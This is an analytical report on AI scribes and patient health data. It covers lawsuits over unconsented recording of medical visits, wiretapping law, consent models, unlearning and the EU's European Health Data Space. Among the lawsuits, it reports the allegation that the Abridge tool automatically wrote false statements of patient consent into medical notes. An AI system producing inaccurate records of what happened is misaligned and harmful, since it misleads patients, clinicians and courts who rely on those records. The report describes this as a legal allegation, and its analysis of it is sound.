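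### Sharp HealthCare and Sutter Health in California

Jose Saucedo went to a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025, three months after Sharp began using Abridge. He learned the visit had been recorded when he later read his medical notes, which included a statement that he "consented" to the recording. He says nobody had asked him. According to the complaint, the clinic apologized, confirmed the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month (De Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

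Saucedo sued Sharp in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025. He wants damages, a correction to his records, and an order barring Sharp from using the tool without valid consent. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. The case was still open in April 2026, when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered it.

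The alleged false entry in the chart could matter beyond this case because the note is usually a hospital's best evidence that a patient agreed. Saucedo alleges that Abridge inserted the statement of consent automatically. If he is right, the same sentence could appear in a chart whether the patient agreed, refused or was never asked. Holland & Knight (2026) list a second California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, that makes a similar allegation about false statements of consent.

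Three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in the federal court for Northern California on 8 April 2026. They allege that neither system had a standard procedure for getting consent, a required script for clinicians, or a reliable light or sound to show that the app was recording. Their complaint is less detailed than Saucedo's. It dates their visits to the previous six months but does not describe what the clinicians told each patient or how the patients found out about the recordings.

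Sutter replied that it takes patient privacy seriously and carefully evaluates the technology it uses, according to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*. EMARKETER noted that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission. The script helps Abridge show that it expected clinicians to ask, but makes it harder for a hospital to explain why its clinicians did not.

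### Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania

A suit over Allegheny Health Network's use of Abridge relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, O'Brien (2026) reported on 5 November in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. The suit also appears to claim unjust enrichment, meaning that a defendant should give up a benefit it would be unfair to keep.

Allegheny has 14 hospitals and belongs to Highmark Health, which also owns a health insurer. When Highmark announced its partnership with Abridge (2025), the companies planned to use doctors' conversations with patients both to write notes and to handle prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment in advance. This could spare patients a long wait. But a patient who agrees to let an app take notes for her doctor may not expect the conversation to affect whether her insurer will pay.

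In two recent Pennsylvania cases, patients brought wiretapping claims over hospital websites, saying that tracking software had passed information about their health to other companies. A court dismissed the claim against Highlands Healthcare in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had not given enough detail, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026). In July, a federal judge let a similar claim against Warren General Hospital go ahead, according to Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row*. The rulings suggest that Pennsylvania's wiretapping law can apply to a hospital's software, but patients will probably need to describe what the software captured from them.

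### Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio

The newest suit puts the most emphasis on AI training. A mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in November 2026. Her two children had received care there, including mental health services. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes her complaint, which says nobody told the family the AI tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room".

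The complaint also alleges that Abridge used conversations on its servers to improve its products, and that the hospital sometimes left this out when it asked parents for consent. The complaint calls families' private disclosures "raw materials" for AI. Doe wants damages and an order barring the hospital from using the software.

Dayton Children's told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations and uses secure technology that complies with HIPAA. Even if it does, that may not answer the complaint, because a hospital can comply with HIPAA when it shares recordings with a business associate and still break a state law on recording or confidentiality.

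The Dayton case was almost certainly still a proposed class action when Van Alstin wrote that it "has been awarded class-action status". WHIO had reported the filing only two days earlier, and a judge normally certifies a class after months of argument and evidence. The classes in the Sharp and Sutter suits are also only proposed.

Certifying a class may be difficult because some clinicians presumably asked every patient for consent, and others may have asked none. The Sutter complaint defines its class as patients whom the system recorded without informed consent or after they had refused, so a court might have to find out what happened in each exam room. The plaintiffs hope to avoid this by showing that the hospitals had no proper consent procedure. Andrew Prismall's case against Google failed on a related problem, since he could rely only on facts that 1.6 million patients shared.

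### Why the patients use wiretapping law

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. Matt Dinerstein instead sued the University of Chicago for breach of contract, but he could not show that he had lost money. Several recording and confidentiality laws set the damages in advance, so patients who sue under them do not have to show a financial loss. The Sutter complaint cites the amounts below.

| Law | What it forbids | What a patient can claim |
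|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Using or disclosing protected health information without a permitted reason | Nothing |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Negligently releasing medical information | $1,000 without proof of harm, plus any actual damages |
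| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting a private conversation | Up to $10,000 |

If a court accepted Saucedo's estimate of 100,000 patients and awarded each of them $5,000 for a single recording, Sharp would owe $500 million. The Sutter plaintiffs want every recorded visit to count as a separate violation. Even a small chance of a judgment that large gives a hospital a strong reason to settle.

Wiretapping law also fits the facts of these cases better than the claims in *Dinerstein* did. Judge Pallmeyer saw no resemblance between passing on records and wiretapping, but secretly recording a medical visit is much closer to wiretapping. Plaintiffs in federal court must still show standing, but they can point to an actual recording, not only a risk of re-identification.

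The protection depends heavily on the state. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. Ohio law and the federal Wiretap Act usually require only one participant to agree, who can be the doctor. Both make an exception if the recording was made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Jane Doe may therefore have a harder case than Saucedo if she relies on the recording alone, so her allegations about what Abridge did with it matter more.

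### Whether the vendor is a third party

Under section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation, so a wiretapping claim depends on whether the software company is an outsider to the conversation or only supplies a tool to someone taking part.

California courts have used two tests to decide whether the vendor is a third party to the conversation. Under the "extension" test, a vendor that only records and processes the conversation for its customer is an extension of that customer, not a third party. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, even if nobody has shown that it did.

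Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* on 11 August 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's, which used ConverseNow's AI assistant to handle calls. She alleged that ConverseNow had intercepted and recorded her call, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Illston allowed the claims to proceed. Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint* cites *Ambriz v. Google*, from the same federal court, as adopting the capability test in February 2025.

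Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* describes a ruling that let a claim proceed because the vendor had access to the data and could have trained on them, and the caller allegedly had not consented. The law firm sees similar issues in the suits over medical scribes. But these are early rulings, in which judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and another judge could prefer the extension test. A phone call about a pizza also differs from a medical visit, where a HIPAA contract normally binds the vendor.

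Under the capability test, the terms of that contract could decide the case. Abridge's *Privacy Policy* says that the company handles hospitals' data "solely on behalf of our customers" and follows their instructions. If the contracts allow no other use of the data, Abridge has a good argument that it is only a tool under either test. But the policy also says that each hospital's agreement, not the policy itself, governs this data.

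Abridge reserves broader rights over recordings that patients make themselves with its service. Its *Patient Terms of Use Agreement* gives the company ownership of "derivatives", which can include de-identified data, and lets it use them for "any lawful business purpose", such as improving the service. These terms do not show what Sharp or Dayton Children's agreed to.

Another vendor's contract, Altera's *Sunrise Thread AI Specific Terms* (2025), defines a hospital client's data to include recordings and transcripts. It lets Altera de-identify this material and use it "during and after the Agreement Term, for any purpose" that the law allows, including training its other products.

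A clause like Altera's gives the vendor the permission HIPAA requires to de-identify records, but under the capability test it could also be evidence that the vendor is a third party. The vendor could reply that it may reuse only de-identified data, so it has no right to use the patient's actual conversation for its own purposes. That reply is more convincing for a transcript than for audio, because voiceprints are on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers.

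The hospitals could still lose even if Abridge is only a tool. Section 632 of the California law bans recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and it applies to participants as well as outsiders. The Sutter plaintiffs rely on section 632 and do not name Abridge as a defendant. In their case, whether clinicians asked for consent may matter more than what Abridge was able to do.

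### Who can have the recording

In March 2026, an AI scribe was running during Gail Renee Raphael's video visit with her primary care doctor. She later asked for the recording, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* A judge in Washington State's Clark County Superior Court ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that she had no right to it.

The judge regarded the audio as kept by the clinic for administrative purposes, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The association, which represents doctors, calls the decision one of the first of its kind in the country. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

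Comparing recordings to a doctor's rough notes is reasonable up to a point. Doctors have always thrown away their rough notes after writing up a visit, and deleting audio quickly protects patients if someone later breaks into the vendor's systems. But rough notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down, and doctors do not normally send them to a software company. If a contract lets the vendor keep a de-identified transcript, it could keep using a version of the conversation that the patient cannot get.

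The recording may also be the only neutral evidence of whether the doctor asked for consent. A patient who sues can demand relevant evidence from the other side, but only if it still exists. Saucedo's appointment was in July and he sued in late November, so if the vendor deleted the audio after about a month, it was gone well before then.

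## Opt-in, opt-out or no choice: the arguments and the evidence

The patients who sued over recorded visits say that nobody asked them. Some ethicists argue that researchers should not have to ask, at least when they use existing records without names. The argument has four premises:

1. Consent protects people from harm.
2. Research on de-identified records does almost no harm.
3. If patients can refuse, the remaining records will not represent everyone, and research on them will be less reliable.
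4. Everyone receives care that doctors learned from earlier patients, so everyone should contribute to the care of later ones.

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, base the duty to contribute on "easy rescue", the principle that people should help when the burden on them is small and the benefit to others is great. According to Ploug's reply, *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020), they want ethics committees to allow low-risk uses of records without consent by default, and a national authority to be able to grant exemptions for riskier ones.

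Faden and colleagues derive a similar duty from the idea of a learning health care system, in which hospitals continually study the care they give. According to *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*, one of the seven obligations in their framework is to contribute to the common purpose of improving care. *What makes public health studies ethical?* adds that patients have this obligation only under limited conditions, and only for learning that is part of their care. This obligation is therefore a better fit for a hospital that predicts falls among its own patients than for a company that builds a product to sell elsewhere.

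According to *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, Larson and colleagues think it is more useful to treat medical image data as a resource for society than to ask whether the hospital or the patient owns it.

### What patients risk and what they owe

Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate that an American patient's electronic record has a 0.02% chance of being breached each year. Ploug replies that exposure can cause shame or fear even if nobody misuses the information, and that people who worry about privacy may avoid care. In studies Ploug cites, 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because of such worries. If AI training led more patients to withhold information, their care would suffer and their records would be less accurate.

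Those studies covered privacy worries in general, so they are not evidence that research on de-identified records has this effect. The I-MED case is more relevant, because some patients reportedly avoided its clinics over the sharing of scans that the regulator later judged de-identified.

A model can also harm people without identifying them. Suppose it learns that patients over 90 who live alone recover poorly from hip surgery, and an insurer uses the model to refuse them rehabilitation. Ruth Calder would lose out even if she had kept her record out of the training data, because the model could have learned the same pattern from other patients. Harm to groups is therefore a better argument for restricting what companies do with a model than for asking each patient for consent.

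Consent also lets people refuse to have their records used for a purpose they reject, even if that use does not harm them. Ruth might not want her record to help an insurer turn down claims. Ploug argues that ethics committees cannot adequately protect individuals' values. A defender of use without consent could answer that people also pay taxes for policies they oppose. But taxpayers can vote the government out, while patients have no reserved seat on the council that oversees Epic's Cosmos.

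Ploug also doubts that the principle of easy rescue creates a duty to share records. Rescue means preventing harm, but a study may find nothing, confirm what doctors already know, or lead to a treatment that few people can afford. Giving blood is a more reliable way to help. Ploug concludes that the duty to help is "imperfect", meaning people should help others but may choose how.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, whose work Ploug discusses, thinks the state may organize citizens' duty to help and decide to some extent who benefits. This could justify letting a public health service use everyone's records. But Greenspan is thinking mainly of taxes, and finds it harder to justify making people contribute in other ways.

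The reciprocity argument is weakest when a company profits. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* describes a German survey in which 90% of supporters of data donation and 80% of opponents agreed that patients who benefit from research should contribute to it. Only 54% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents favored making patient data available to companies. Hospitals need someone to turn research into working products, but the patients who supplied the records may then have to pay for those products.

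### Why asking is difficult

Asking patients for consent lets them act on their own values instead of relying on a committee's view of what is harmless. This works only if they understand the request, but in a 2023 survey cited in Understanding Patient Data's *State of the Nation Report* (2026), 61% of the British public said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data.

Researchers often cannot say in advance what they will use patients' records for. *Contextual Anonymization for Secondary Use of Big Data in Biomedical Research* points out that large research collections exist for future studies that nobody can predict, and that specific consent for each one would be a "massive administrative burden". At £1 a letter, writing once to the 57 million people in Foresight's training data would cost £57 million. Repeated requests may also tire people, so they pay less attention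 to each one. Broad consent avoids repeated requests, but patients then agree to uses that nobody has described.

Richter and Krawczak (2024), in *How to Elucidate Consent-Free Research Use of Medical Data*, propose allowing research without consent and teaching the public about it instead. Better information is worth having, but it may not increase support. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 people in May 2026, found that people who knew more about the uses of health data were not necessarily more supportive.

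### What happens when researchers ask

The clearest evidence on consent rates comes from a randomized trial in South Australia, where researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination records to their hospital records. Half the mothers had to reply to opt in, and 21% did. The other half had to reply to opt out, and only 4% did, so 96% of their children stayed in. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviews this trial and 14 other studies.

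Each mother received one of the two letters at random, so about three-quarters of the mothers would probably have ignored either one. Whether they took part depended on the default. Neither 21% nor 96% is a good measure of how many mothers wanted to take part.

In the 13 studies that used only an opt-in, 84% of people agreed on average, but the rate ranged from 19% to 99%. Three large studies supplied 83% of the people in that average, and all three made the request during a phone interview, at hospital registration or during a visit. The way researchers asked seems to matter a great deal:

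| How researchers asked for opt-in consent | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| By post | 56.5% |
| In conversation | 85.5% |
| On a form at registration or intake | 90.3% |
| For one specific study | 79.2% |
| For a range of research | 90.1% |

These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences may explain part of the gaps. Still, an opt-in system can include most patients if someone asks them directly, though this takes staff time and patients may find it hard to say no to the people who are about to treat them. None of the studies was about training AI.

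Patients who do not consent can differ from those who do. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, consent was missing for 8% of women under 50 and 27% of those aged 80 or over. Cancer had spread in 13% of the women whose consent was missing, compared with 3% of the others. Some of these women may never have received the form, so the figures may reflect clinics' failures as well as patients' wishes. In a British study of anemia, people from deprived areas were less likely to consent than those from affluent areas.

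De Man and colleagues conclude in their review that opt-in samples contain too many men and healthy, educated and well-off people, but the evidence for some of this is thin. Only one of the four opt-in studies that compared the sexes found that women agreed less often. Older people were less likely to agree in two studies and more likely in the Australian trial. The review is good evidence that an opt-in can bias a dataset, but it cannot be used to predict which patients a new dataset will miss. They found only two studies of opt-outs, in which the differences were smaller.

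Ploug calls the mere possibility of such bias a weak reason to make participation compulsory. A Dutch code of conduct treats it as a reason to use an opt-out. It allows researchers to skip consent if asking would produce a low or selective response that they could not correct for, provided the research is in the public interest and they leave out anyone who objects.

### How refusals can mislead a model

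The effect of refusals on a model depends on which patients refuse as well as how many. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients with broken hips will return within 30 days. It has records of 10,000 such patients, including 500 from an ethnic minority, and 20% of the minority patients return, compared with 10% of the others.

In *Which demographic characteristics are associated with willingness to take part*, 74% of participants agreed to share their data with the NHS, universities and other organizations, and South Asian participants were 0.85 times as likely to agree as white participants. If the same ratio applied at the hospital and 76% of its other patients agreed, about 65% of the minority would agree, or 325 people.

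Suppose the model estimates each group's risk as the share *p* of its *n* patients who returned. The typical error due to chance is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Minority patients | All records | Refusals unrelated to illness | Sicker patients refuse more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records available | 500 | 325 | 325 |
| Patients who returned | 100 | 65 | 45 |
| Estimated risk | 20% | 20% | 14% |
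| Typical chance error, in percentage points | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Losing a third of the records does little damage if the refusals are unrelated to illness. In the last column, 70% of the patients who stayed well agreed but only 45% of those who returned did, and the model underestimates the risk by six points. If the hospital offers home visits to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, the minority patients will miss out even though they need the visits most.

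The hospital might not notice if it tests the model only on patients who agreed, because the test data will have the same gap. Collecting more records in the same way will reduce random error but not the bias.

An opt-out limits the bias because fewer patients are missing from the data. If 5% of the minority patients opted out, and all of them had returned, the estimate would still be 16%. Real models use many details about each patient, which may correct some of the bias, but only if those details account for the missing patients' higher risk.

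### What people think about AI training

Surveys on training AI with health records have had mixed results. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 British adults in March 2026, asking half about data that could identify them and half about data that could not. Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025), in *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, analyzed answers that 6,904 Canadians gave in late 2023. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, surveyed 199 Americans, mostly from minority groups, recruited through a university hospital and a research database.

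| Survey | Use of health data | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | Training AI, identifiable data | 33% | 47% |
| King's College London | Training AI, data that does not identify the person | 40% | 36% |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | AI research with consent | 65% | 35% |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | AI research without consent, de-identified data | 47% | 53% |
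| Rinderknecht and colleagues | Building AI tools | 64% | Not reported |

The British survey had a neutral option and the Canadian one did not, so differences within each survey are more useful than direct comparisons between their percentages. In Britain, removing identifying details raised comfort by only seven points, while men were 17 points more comfortable than women with either kind of data. In Canada, people were 17 points more comfortable when researchers asked for consent than when they used de-identified data without asking.

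These results are evidence against the premise that consent matters only because someone might be identified and harmed. Another explanation is that people do not believe de-identification works. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* reports that participants in eight British focus groups had such doubts, especially about rare conditions.

People also care who gets the data. In the May 2026 tracker, about half of respondents supported the NHS working with universities, but 35% supported it working with technology companies. *Sharing health data for research purposes* reports that 91% of Germans in a 2022 survey would share anonymized data with German universities and about 30% with drug companies. *Health data sharing in Germany* reports a survey in which 43% of respondents would share with public research institutions and 66% were unwilling to share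 with technology companies. That survey asked about "personal health data" rather than anonymized data, which may explain some of the difference between 91% and 43%.

Most people want to know about these uses. In Rinderknecht and colleagues' survey, 91% wanted to be told if their information helped build AI. The larger American surveys were about AI in patients' own care, so they are less direct evidence. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 72% think it is extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about its use. In the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, 54% wanted doctors to ask permission each time they used AI for diagnosis or treatment, and another 32% wanted only to be told.

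People who hear about a specific project can find an opt-out acceptable. Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues (2025), in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, consulted 83 people about training AI on 118,736 patients' records to predict strokes. After reading how the team would handle the data, nearly all accepted an opt-out. A few objected to any sharing with insurance, technology or drug companies. The participants were volunteers, many affected by stroke, and doctors led the discussions, so the wider public might be less favorable.

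Participants also worried that the opt-out would not reach people who rarely use computers or hospitals, so the team put up posters in supermarkets, post offices and GP surgeries. Few national programs seem to publicize their opt-outs well. In the May 2026 tracker, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out, which left them with no more choice than patients whose hospitals do not offer an opt-out.

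The surveys support an opt-out for a medical project that researchers have explained to the public, but they give much less support to letting technology companies use records on the same terms.

### Withdrawing after training

Suppose Ruth learns that a company has trained a model on her record and asks it to stop using her data. The company can delete its copy of the record, but this does not change the model. Training on her record slightly adjusted many parameters that other patients' records also adjusted, so the company cannot separate out and remove her contribution. It may not even be able to find her record to delete it, if the hospital removed her name and kept no code linking the record to her.

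The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without her records, which would be practical occasionally for a small model like Foresight. For a model that takes months to train, a developer is more likely to collect the requests and leave those patients out of the next version, keeping the old model in use until then.

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing a record's effect without retraining the whole model. In one method, the developer divides the patients into, say, 20 groups before training, trains a separate model on each group and combines the predictions. If Ruth withdraws, the developer retrains only her group's model, at about a twentieth of the full cost. But the saving shrinks as more people withdraw. If 20 patients withdraw at random, the expected number of models to retrain is:

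20 × (1 − (19/20)^20) ≈ 13

After 100 withdrawals, nearly all 20 would need retraining. Each model also learns from fewer patients, which is a particular problem for rare diseases.

Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer predicts Ruth's record unusually well. These take less computation, but it is hard to prove that they have removed her influence. The model may still reveal the information in response to prompts that the developer didn't try. Adjusting the model too much can also worsen its predictions for similar patients. No unlearning method affects copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

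Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the model from the start, which makes withdrawal less urgent for a patient who is worried about leaks. It does not help a patient who objects to the purpose, because the company has already used her record to build its product. A chance to refuse before training is worth much more than a right to withdraw afterwards, so hospitals need to announce projects before they begin.

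### Alternatives to asking each patient once

Kass and Faden argue that research ethics has too often reduced respect for patients to consent. According to *Genomic testing in healthcare*, they also want health systems to involve patients in deciding what to study, be open about the research and put the results into practice. Several arrangements could give patients more influence than a consent form or a notice does.

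**Dynamic consent.** Ruth could use an app to let a university train on her record and refuse a company. This would suit patients like those in *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients* (2026), who wanted detailed control, with tighter limits on mental health information. But it would work only for patients who use the app. In the British tracker, 74% had the NHS app or an equivalent, 48% used it regularly, and a third had never looked at their health records. The system would also need a default for patients who never answer, so the choice between opt-in and opt-out would remain. None of the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed used dynamic consent, so they don't show how many people would respond.

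**Patient panels.** The British stroke project has a committee of three people affected by stroke and three members of the public, which meets every six months. At its first two meetings, members accepted sharing anonymized data with researchers and some companies, if patients would benefit. A panel can study a proposal for longer than most patients would and attach conditions to its approval. But six volunteers cannot represent everyone in the data, and a panel that only advises, like the Mayo Clinic's, cannot stop a project. Some patients may not want a panel. Most people in the German survey on reciprocity, whether or not they supported data donation, rejected a role in these decisions for outsiders such as charities, churches and self-help groups.

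**Data trusts.** In a data trust, trustees make decisions about patients' records and have a legal duty to act in the patients' interests. Trustees can negotiate with companies, check that the companies keep to the contract and cut off access if they don't, none of which an individual patient can do. But patients' interests conflict, since some would welcome a company's involvement and others would reject it. A hospital that can already share records lawfully also has little reason to hand the decision to a trust unless the law requires it.

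**Shared revenue.** In Rinderknecht and colleagues' survey, 83% thought patients should be compensated if their information helps develop AI, and the researchers suggest exploring ways to share revenue. Each patient would probably receive little. If a company paid $50 million for the records of ten million patients, each would get $5, before subtracting the cost of finding and paying them. A hospital could instead spend the money on care, which would also benefit patients who are hard to trace.

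Paying patients does not give them a say in how a company uses their records, and it could put the most pressure on those who need the money. It also depends on the hospital receiving money, and neither the University of Chicago nor UCSF would have had any revenue from Google to share.

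## Legislation in Europe and the United States

Hospitals in Europe and the United States have mostly decided for themselves whether to offer patients an opt-out or a seat on a panel. From March 2029, a European Union law, the European Health Data Space (EHDS), will take much of that decision away from hospitals in the EU. A public body will decide whether a company may train a model on patients' records, and patients will have a right to opt out. The United States has no equivalent law, and its limits on training come from HIPAA, a few state laws, and orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

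### One application under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation, Regulation 2025/327, has been in force since March 2025. It requires hospitals, registries, insurers' reimbursement services and makers of health products to supply records for approved secondary uses. A hospital can't refuse because it dislikes the applicant. Businesses with fewer than ten staff and small revenues are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

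The duty to supply records falls on whoever controls the data. According to questions and answers from the European Commission (2026), a company that only runs a hospital's record system does not have to supply the records, because the hospital is the controller. If such a company pooled European records for its own research, as Epic does with American records in Cosmos, it would probably be a controller too and might have to give competitors access to the pooled records.

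Suppose Ruth Calder had broken her hip in Cork, and a fictional Munich company, Hüftwerk, wanted to predict which patients will break another bone. It needs records from Irish and Spanish hospitals. It can send one application, either to the national body in Germany, Ireland or Spain or through a service run by the Commission, and the system forwards it to the other relevant national bodies. The Irish and Spanish bodies each decide on access to data from their own country's hospitals, though either may recognize a permit the other has issued.

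Hüftwerk must name a purpose on the law's list. The list includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, but only as part of scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and that aims to benefit patients, clinicians or health managers. The company must also describe the expected benefit, the data, the safeguards and the computing it needs, and identify every employee who would have access.

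The national body supplies anonymized data if that is enough for the purpose. Hüftwerk would argue that anonymized data isn't enough, because its model has to learn from the order of events in each patient's history. It could then get pseudonymized records, with the key held by the national body or a trusted third party. It must also show a lawful basis under the GDPR for these records.

If Hüftwerk completes its application on 1 June 2029, the law's time limits produce these dates:

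| Step | Usual limit | Usual date | Date with the standard extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| National body decides | 3 months | 1 September 2029 | 1 December 2029 |
| Hospitals deliver the records | 3 months | 1 December 2029 | 1 June 2030 |
| National body opens them to the company | 2 months | 1 February 2030 | 1 August 2030 |

The national body may also give itself more time for the last step. A country can shorten some of the work by designating "trusted" data holders, which run their own secure systems and assess applications to use the data they hold, though the national body still makes the decision.

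Hüftwerk's engineers then train the model in a secure processing environment, the EHDS term for a secure data environment. Only the people listed in the permit may log in, and the system records what they do. They can download only non-personal data, and only after the national body has checked the download. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. The permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The records must be deleted from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

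The fees must be proportionate to the cost of supplying the data. If the national bodies' work costs €6,000 and the hospitals' costs €9,000, Hüftwerk would owe at most about €15,000, however much its model later earns. Hospitals can therefore recover their expenses under this route but cannot bargain for a share of the product or for a license like the one Google gave the University of Chicago. Countries may charge university researchers, public bodies and very small businesses less.

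### Forbidden uses and penalties

A permit does not allow a company to use the records for:

- decisions that harm a person or group, if they have legal, social or economic effects
- job offers, or worse terms for insurance, credit and other services
- advertising or marketing
- products that may harm people or society, such as tobacco, weapons or anything designed to be addictive
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law

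The first two would cover an insurer that trained a model on the records in order to refuse rehabilitation to people like Ruth. It is less clear whether they cover an insurer that buys Hüftwerk's finished model two years later, because the ban applies to people who seek access to the records or process them, and the insurer would do neither. If Hüftwerk had planned the sale from the start, it would have sought access for a forbidden purpose, but a regulator would have to prove that.

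A company that uses records for a forbidden purpose, tries to identify patients or takes personal data out of the secure environment can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% limit is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so Hüftwerk's maximum would be €20 million. For less serious failures, the limits are halved. The national body can also revoke the permit and seek to exclude the company from the system for up to five years. A hospital that delivers records late can face a penalty for each day of delay. Each country decides whether public bodies such as state hospitals pay the separate administrative fines.

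Patients can claim compensation if they prove that a violation caused them actual harm. The harm does not have to be financial, whereas Matt Dinerstein had to show a financial loss in Chicago.

### The right to opt out

Under the EHDS, Ruth can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. Opting out affects only permits issued afterwards. If the Irish body approves Hüftwerk's application on 1 September and she opts out on 1 October, the hospital may still send her record in December, and the company can use it until the permit ends.

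Nobody has to write to Ruth about the application. The national body must publish it soon after receiving it, and its decision, with reasons for any refusal, within 30 working days. So she would have had about three months to notice the application on a website and opt out. Few patients will watch for such notices, so a general opt-out made in advance will be the only practical protection for most people who object.

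Countries may make an exception to the opt-out for public health bodies and organizations working for a public authority. The exception covers official statistics, policymaking, public health and research "for important reasons of public interest", and applies only if the applicant cannot get the data any other way in time. Hüftwerk could not use it to build an ordinary commercial product. But in a country that adopts the exception, an eligible applicant could get Ruth's data despite her refusal.

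The opt-out has two further limits. First, a hospital that no longer needs to know whose records it holds does not have to keep identifying details just to find the people who object. Second, the right covers only secondary use under the EHDS. If a hospital shared records with a company under a separate legal arrangement, it would have to follow the GDPR and national law, but Ruth's EHDS opt-out would not automatically apply.

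### Preparations and disputes in 2026

By 26 March 2027, countries must designate their national bodies and the Commission must adopt most of the technical rules. Access to ordinary health records begins on 26 March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data, research cohorts and data on social and behavioral influences on health follow in 2031.

Much of the detail is still in draft. The Commission published draft rules for the cross-border network on 1 September 2026 and took comments until 29 September (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*). The EU project TEHDAS2 has been writing guidance for the national bodies, including its *Guideline for health data access bodies on fees and penalties for non-compliance* (2026). The project's guidance on telling the public how their records are used was still out for consultation in June (Henry-Eude, *European Health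 Data Space (EHDS)*, 2026). The project ends in December.

The national bodies may also interpret the law differently. In April, the European Commission (2026) adopted rules for the EHDS Board, which coordinates these bodies, but the guidelines the Board can issue under these rules are not binding. HOPE (2026), a federation of European hospitals, had objected that the draft rules left out the forum where hospitals and other groups are supposed to advise the Board.

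CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, thinks data holders will end up doing unpaid work, because they must describe their datasets for a public catalogue whether or not anyone asks for the data. It wants the fees paid by data users to cover this time, with lower fees for universities and other non-commercial users. DIGITALEUROPE's *Safeguarding IP and trade secrets in the EHDS* (2025) asks that companies holding data be able to set the confidentiality level and access conditions for each dataset. The law instead leaves protective measures to the national body, which must refuse access if it cannot adequately control a serious risk to trade secrets. This seems better, because a company that set its own conditions could use them to keep data from its rivals.

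Finland has run a similar system since 2020. Its permit authority, Findata, approves secondary uses of health and social care records and combines data from different sources. Many early applicants waited longer than the three months the law allowed. Researchers also complained about the fees and about a rule, in force since 2022, that they analyze the records only in audited secure environments. The rule made it harder to work with colleagues abroad.

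Finland's experience suggests that the EHDS deadlines will be hard to meet, since the new bodies will deal with many more data holders and with applications that cross borders. It is less useful as a guide to commercial AI, because the Finnish law normally allowed a company developing a product to get only statistics. To use individual patients' records, the company had to be doing scientific research. The EHDS counts product development as a form of research, so Hüftwerk can apply for individual records.

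### When a trained model is personal data

Hüftwerk can download its model only if the model is not personal data, and the EHDS contains no test for deciding this. If the model has memorized a patient's history, downloading it could amount to downloading part of her record.

The best guidance on when an AI model counts as anonymous is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Ireland's authority requested the opinion, and in December 2024 the Board answered that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must examine each case. For a model to count as anonymous, two risks must be insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Regulators should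 consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

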